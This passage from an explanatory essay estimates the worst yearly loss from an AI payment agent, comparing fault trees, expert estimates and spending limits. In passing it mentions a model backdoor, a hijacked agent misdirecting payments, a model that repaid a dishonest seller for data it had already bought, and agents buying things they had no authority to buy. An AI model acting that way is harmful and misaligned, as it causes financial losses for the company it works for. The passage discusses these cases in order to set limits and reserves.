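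The ceiling gives the size of the loss, but the European capital rule can also require the insurer to decide whether the annual probability is above or below 0.5%. If the insurer puts the chance of the backdoor at 0.4% and has no other catastrophe risks, the rule requires no capital for it. At 0.6%, the rule requires close to $400 million.

A policy limit makes misjudging the probability much less expensive. The table shows the average yearly cost per exposed policy if every claim reaches the limit.

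| Yearly probability | $2 million limit | $100,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $100,000 | $5,000 |

With the $2 million limit, the cost ranges from 13% of the $15,000 premium to almost seven times the premium, so no single price is defensible. With the lower limit, it ranges from under 1% of the premium to a third. An insurer could reasonably set the limit first, based on what it can afford to lose, and then ask underwriters for a range of probabilities. It might charge $1,000, learn years later that the probability was closer to 1 in 20, and still be solvent and able to raise the price.

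## One payment agent estimated in several ways

Companies that run agents also have to set limits using only rough probabilities. For example, an invented company has an agent that makes 2 million payments a year, averaging $500 each. The agent can pay up to $250,000 at a time, and a second program checks every payment before it is sent. In its first three months, the agent has made 500,000 payments without a serious loss, meaning a loss of at least $10,000 after any recovery. Wrong payments with the same cause count as one loss. The company wants to know what size of single loss it has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year.

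### What the clean record allows

By the rule of three, the record is compatible with up to 6 serious losses per million payments, or 12 a year. For a central estimate, a common Bayesian method treats the record as if it contained half an event in a quarter of a year, which gives 2 a year. Another common method adds a whole event and gives 4 a year. Both are meant to be neutral, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that after zero events the estimate is quite sensitive to this choice.

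The record says nothing about severity, so the company has to borrow a tail from elsewhere. One candidate is a Pareto tail that starts at $10,000 and has an exponent of 1.5. A more pessimistic one uses the 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber events. That exponent describes how many companies an event hits, so it serves here only as a stress test. The single-loss approximation gives

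loss = $10,000 × (lambda/0.01)^(1/alpha)

With 2 events a year, the estimate is $342,000 for the lighter tail and $12.9 million for the heavier one. With 12 events a year, it is $1.1 million for the lighter tail and $145 million for the heavier one. The highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest.

Another clean year would lower the upper bound to 2.4 events and the central estimate to 0.4. The four answers would then run from $117,000 to $16.5 million, still a 140-fold range.

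The company can at least check whether its agent could lose such sums. The agent makes about 228 payments an hour. If each payment were $500 and every one went wrong, the company would lose $342,000 in three hours, $12.9 million in nearly five days and $145 million in 53 days. If somebody compares the bank statement with the invoices every morning, an ordinary error seems very unlikely to reach $145 million. A thief who controlled the agent could steal that much with 580 payments of $250,000, which would take two and a half hours at the usual pace.

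### Building the frequency from its steps

A fault tree is another way to estimate the frequency. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 contains an error that could cost $10,000 or more, the check misses 1 such error in 100, and the company fails to recover the money 1 time in 10. There would then be 200 such errors a year, of which 2 would get past the check and 0.2 would become serious losses.

If a tenth of the errors also disable the check, perhaps because both programs read the same corrupted supplier record, the check misses 10.9% of errors and the tree gives 2.2 serious losses a year. The clean record isn't enough to tell which version is right, because it had a 95% chance of occurring under the first and a 58% chance under the second.

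Planting 100 errors would show which version is right with fairly little effort. The check should miss about 1 of them under the first version and 11 under the second. Some of the errors have to start in the supplier records, or the test won't cover the shared cause.

The error rate is harder to estimate. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 tasks each and made no payment or budget errors. By the rule of three, these models could still make such errors in almost 4% of tasks, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without one.

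In the same benchmark, a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. An agent with that weakness will probably make the same mistake whenever the situation comes up.

Ordinary company payments often go wrong. Trustmi, which sells software to prevent payment errors, says it stopped errors affecting $1 in every $48 of payments, about half of them duplicates, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected*. This is the vendor's own figure, and it is based on dollars rather than the number of payments. If 1 payment in 48 contained a serious error, the first version of the tree would predict 42 serious losses a year, and the chance of 500,000 clean payments would be about 1 in 33,000. The clean record therefore rules out an error rate that high, unless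 the safeguards work much better than the tree assumes.

How much of a mistaken payment can be recovered depends on who holds the money. In February 2026 an employee of the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb entered a payment in bitcoin instead of Korean won and gave customers 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion. The exchange froze the accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins, according to The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users*. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exchange later paid users about $1.6 million in compensation.

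Bithumb could do this because it ran the accounts that received the bitcoins. A company that pays suppliers at other banks has to ask for its money back, and under European Union rules an instant transfer must reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds. The company may not be able to pass the loss to its own bank either. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). If the company never recovered anything, the two versions of the tree would give 2 and 22 serious losses a year.

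### Three experts who disagree

The company also asks three experts, who expect 0.05, 0.5 and 5 serious losses a year. The arithmetic mean is 1.85 and the geometric mean is 0.5. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the better choice, because the chance of a very large loss is almost proportional to the frequency of serious losses.

The company can also combine the experts' answers with the agent's record. If the rate were 5 losses a year, the chance of a first quarter with no losses would be 29%, compared with 88% and 99% under the other two answers. Weighting the experts by these probabilities lowers the arithmetic mean to 0.89 losses a year. This is legitimate only if the experts answered before hearing about the clean record, because otherwise the company counts the same evidence twice.

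### What the agent is allowed to spend

The $250,000 limit applies to each payment separately. A fault that repeats for a day could affect about 5,480 payments, and if each were at the limit, the total would be $1.4 billion. *SoK (2026)*, a review of payments between agents on blockchains, notes more generally that rules for individual transactions don't account for cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed the intended budget.

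Small payments can add up quickly too. On Christmas Day 2021, Santander's UK bank sent out £130 million in 75,000 duplicate payments, an average of about £1,700 each (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*).

The loss could exceed even $1.4 billion, because a faulty agent may pay faster than the normal pace used to calculate that figure. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight Capital's faulty software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm's controls could not stop orders that took it over its total capital threshold. Without a limit on total payments, an agent stuck in a loop can keep paying until it has used up the account balance and any credit line.

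Suppose the company sets a daily limit of $5 million, almost twice the $2.7 million that the agent pays on an average day. The limit holds however fast the agent makes payments, but it resets every morning, so a fault that nobody notices for three days could cost $15 million.

The limit also has to be a hard stop outside the agent's control. In 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader overrode a pop-up alert, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Britain's financial conduct regulator, the FCA, criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole order. EU banks must let customers set a daily or per-transaction maximum for instant euro transfers and must refuse any transfer that would exceed it. The company would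 need a separate limit for its other payments.

Sometimes it helps to limit the number of changes as well as the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, which may switch one of them to an approved alternative recipient. A cap on the total value switched must be at least 12 units so that the agent can switch the largest payment. But a hijacked agent could then switch all three small payments and send the large one to its old recipient after the company had chosen the new one, so all 24 units would go to the wrong recipients. Allowing only one switch reduces the worst case to 16 units, the large payment plus one small one. The invented company could similarly limit how many suppliers' bank details the agent may change in a day.

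Spending limits can't prevent bad payments that fall within them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still buy something it had no authority to buy. Limits also don't cap losses that occur outside the account, such as those from a leak of suppliers' bank details.

### The estimates side by side

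The table shows the single loss that the company has a 1% chance of exceeding in a year. The last column applies the $5 million daily limit to the heavier tail and assumes that somebody stops any fault within a day. A $5 million entry in that column is the most the company could lose.

| Source of the frequency | Serious losses a year | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 0.74 | Exponent 0.74 with daily limit |
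|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree, independent failures | 0.2 | $74,000 | $573,000 | $573,000 |
| Experts, geometric mean | 0.5 | $136,000 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Experts, arithmetic mean | 1.85 | $325,000 | $11.6 million | $5 million |
| Clean record, Bayesian estimate | 2 | $342,000 | $12.9 million | $5 million |
| Fault tree, shared cause | 2.2 | $362,000 | $14.5 million | $5 million |
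| Clean record, 95% upper bound | 12 | $1.1 million | $145 million | $5 million |

Three of the frequencies are close to 2 only because of the numbers chosen for the example, so their agreement is not evidence that 2 is right.

Without the daily limit, the estimate depends heavily on both the frequency and the tail. Going from the lowest frequency to the highest multiplies the estimate by 15 with the lighter tail and by about 250 with the heavier one. Switching to the heavier tail multiplies it by 8 at the lowest frequency and by 128 at the highest.

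The company can narrow its estimate of the frequency within months by planting errors and counting clean payments, as long as the agent and the check stay the same. Estimating the exponent would take dozens of actual losses, which probably means pooling data with companies that run similar agents. The company can learn about severity sooner by staging a harmless repeated fault and timing how long it takes somebody to stop it. If that always happens within an hour, a fault that misdirects every payment at the usual pace and size costs about $114,000. The company would learn much less from the drill about a thief who picks large payments and hides them.

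### Three decisions

The daily limit is the easiest decision, even though it might cost more than it saves. If sorting out blocked payments on busy days costs $20,000 a year, the limit isn't worth it with 0.2 losses a year and the lighter tail, where it would save only about $180 a year on average. With 12 losses a year and the heavier tail, it would save about $7.7 million a year on average, even if losses could never exceed $1.4 billion without it. The company should set the limit because it can't tell which case it is in, and going without the limit in the second case could bankrupt it.

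An insurance premium is harder to set. Suppose an insurer covers each serious loss from the first dollar, up to $1 million. At 2 losses a year, it would pay an average of $56,000 with the lighter tail and $198,000 with the heavier one. The policy limit reduces the effect of the exponent to a factor of 3.5, but the payout is still proportional to the frequency, which ranges from 0.2 to 12. No single first-year price is right across that range. An insurer could still offer a policy if it can change the price soon, because at 12 losses a year it has a 95% chance of seeing a claim within three months. At 0.2 a year, the company would be overpaying and might prefer to bear the losses itself.

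The capital the company needs depends almost entirely on the daily limit. Without a limit, the estimates in the table would justify a reserve of anywhere from $74,000 to $145 million. The limit lets the company reserve $5 million for each day that a fault might go unnoticed, without estimating the frequency or the exponent. Those two still affect how often the company would have to refill the reserve. In the most pessimistic case, it has an 11% chance of at least one $5 million loss in a year and a 0.7% chance of two or more.
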